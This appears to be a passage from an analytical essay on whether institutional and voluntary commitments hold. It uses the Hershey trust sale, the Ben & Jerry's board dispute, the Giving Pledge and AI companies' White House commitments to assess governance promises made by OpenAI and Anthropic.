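Hershey, the American chocolate company, has the kind of charitable owner that the Danish study left out. Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, endowed a school for orphans in 1909, and in 1918 he gave its trust control of his company. By 2002 the trust had 77% of the votes. That summer its trustees put the company up for sale, saying they needed to diversify the trust's investments.

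Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, according to Fortune (2016). But employees and residents of the town Hershey had built feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court.

On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to any sale. According to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's appeal ruling, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), he found that a buyer would probably cut jobs and that nobody could undo a completed sale. He also found that the trust had more income than the school needed, and that the trustees hadn't explained why they wanted to sell the whole stake instead of keeping a controlling one. The trustees said they were only exploring their options, which the judge called "an affront to the intelligence". The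 appeals court upheld the order two weeks later, without deciding whether an attorney general may block an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public.

The trustees soon gave up on the sale. The judge later ordered them to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell the controlling stake, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The share price fell back to $65 after the trustees abandoned the sale. If the trust owned about a third of the stock then, as it did in 2016, roughly $900 million of that loss fell on a charity for children. Share prices don't measure what the town would have lost from a sale, and the judge thought that Milton Hershey had cared about the town as well as the school.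 But Klick and Sitkoff point out that the official responsible for protecting the charity had a conflict of interest while seeking votes from the people who most wanted to stop the sale.

This is encouraging for the part of OpenAI's arrangement that relies on California's attorney general. The attorney general has no veto, but in Pennsylvania a quick application to a court was enough to stop trustees who had the legal power to sell. But a sale is a single, visible event, and a court would find it much harder to intervene against years of new share issues or a foundation that spends too little. An attorney general might also care more about jobs in California than about people abroad who are supposed to benefit from OpenAI.

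The Hershey trust kept control, but it still wasn't well run. In 2016 it dismissed an executive who had pleaded guilty to fraud connected with campaign contributions. It also dismissed a compliance chief that year, whose letter about the trust's internal feuds had leaked.

### An independent board at Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement provided for an independent board to protect the brand and its social mission, as the founders had insisted. The arrangement mostly worked for two decades. It started to break down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank.

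- **2022.** Unilever arranges to sell the local brand rights to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, so that sales can continue. Ben & Jerry's sues to stop the deal, arguing that it breaks the merger agreement, Fortune (2022) reports. The two sides settle later that year.
- **2024.** Ben & Jerry's sues again, and eventually accuses Unilever of censoring its political statements and breaking the settlement.
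- **September 2025.** Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, leaves after 47 years because he believes the brand has lost its independence (Chapman (2025), in *Jerry of Ben & Jerry’s quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed ‘independence’*).
- **December 2025.** Unilever spins off its ice cream business as a separate company, Magnum. Directors of Ben & Jerry's face new term limits, compulsory training and what the board calls an "allegiance pledge", according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025).
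- **January 2026.** Six of the eight directors have gone, three of them because of a nine-year limit that Magnum applied retroactively. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) describes the remaining two as linked to Magnum and Unilever.
- **March 2026.** The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the brand funds, wins permission to join the lawsuit (Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026)). It says that the company has stopped its funding.

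Magnum says the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). In its defence, Unilever goes further and argues that the parent company keeps ultimate authority and that the social mission must be nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

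On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. Stempel, in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, explains that the judge relied on the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, which didn't give the independent directors or the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

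The two claims that survived in full are about money. Ben & Jerry's says that Unilever failed to pay $2.5 million to the company and $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers, both of which it had promised in the 2022 settlement. The owners agreed to let those claims proceed for now, so the judge didn't have to rule on them. But it is easier to check whether a company has paid a stated sum than to settle what it means to respect a board's independence.

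Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a much stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was. The trust has power at the top of the company, while Ben & Jerry's was a subsidiary whose owner controlled nearly everything else. But the two arrangements are similar in who may enforce the terms. If Anthropic and its stockholders changed the trust improperly, the public could do no more about it than Ben & Jerry's customers could in their case.

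An ice cream brand's political opinions also cost its owner very little compared with what an AI company might lose by delaying a model. Unilever still fought over them for years, so an independent board at an AI company should expect more pressure and less time to respond.

### The Giving Pledge

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die, but nobody enforces the promise.

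The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* examined the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. It found that only Laura and John Arnold, among those still living, had already given away half their wealth. Of all 22 American signatories who have died, eight had met the pledge, though some estates were still being settled. The institute wants higher taxes on the rich and openly criticizes the pledge, but it has published its data.

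The result for signatories who have died is more telling, because living signatories can still keep the promise. The institute's measure also makes early gifts look small, because it counts them at their original value while the donor's remaining fortune grows. It divides everything a person has given by the sum of those gifts and the person's current wealth. Suppose someone with $10 billion gives away $4 billion, or 40%, and the other $6 billion then triples to $18 billion. The institute would now put that person's giving at 18% (4/22).

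Growth of this sort explains much of the shortfall. The combined wealth of the 32 original signatories who are still billionaires has risen by 166% since 2010, after inflation, to $908 billion. The institute calculates that they would have to give another $367 billion to meet the pledge today. That implies they have given about $174 billion so far, roughly a sixth of their current wealth and past giving combined.

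About 80% of what the original signatories have given went to private foundations, which may hold it for many years. Foundations set up by living signatories paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, well above the legal minimum of about 5%, but the donors often still decide where the money goes. Fortune (2025) reported that about a quarter of signatories have known donations of less than $1 million over ten years, though some may be giving privately.

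Breaking the pledge may also be getting easier. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signatories to withdraw (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Cowen (2026), who welcomes the trend, notes that some have backed out and that only a handful of people joined in 2024 and 2025. A voluntary promise relies on embarrassment, and withdrawing is less embarrassing once prominent people start treating it as sensible. Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the institute's study, still doesn't think the pledge should shut down, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025).

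The promise by Anthropic's founders is easier to check than a promise about total wealth, because 80% of a founder's present holding is a fixed number of shares. But the promise has no deadline, so nobody can say that a founder is late. The pledges are also unusually large for seven people. At the offer price, they are worth more than half of the $206 billion that all the original signatories of the Giving Pledge have given in 15 years.

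### AI companies' commitments to the White House

AI companies' own record on such promises is short. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and supporting research on problems such as cancer and climate change. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments and no system for checking compliance.

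In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of compliance. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreeing about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

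A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company had done without publishing it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them didn't make models that produce either.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but it also reports that no company got full marks, which rules out the higher figure. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Still, for each of the three questions, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably have said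 more.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the promises that suit them. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did. If so, the commitments may have changed companies' behavior less than the scores suggest.

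Their main recommendations also apply to promises of money. A commitment should state what would count as keeping it, and the company should publish evidence that outsiders can check. A promise to pay out 3% of a fund's value by the end of each year would pass that test, but a promise to "support research on society's greatest challenges" or to use the fund for the public's benefit would not.

The study is more relevant than the oil fund and ice cream examples in that it covers many of the same companies that now promise to share their gains. But the White House commitments cost little to keep. Publishing a safety report or rewarding people who find security flaws takes a tiny part of a large company's budget. Keeping these commitments is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep a more expensive promise. OpenAI, which had the highest score, removed its profit cap about two months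 after the study appeared.
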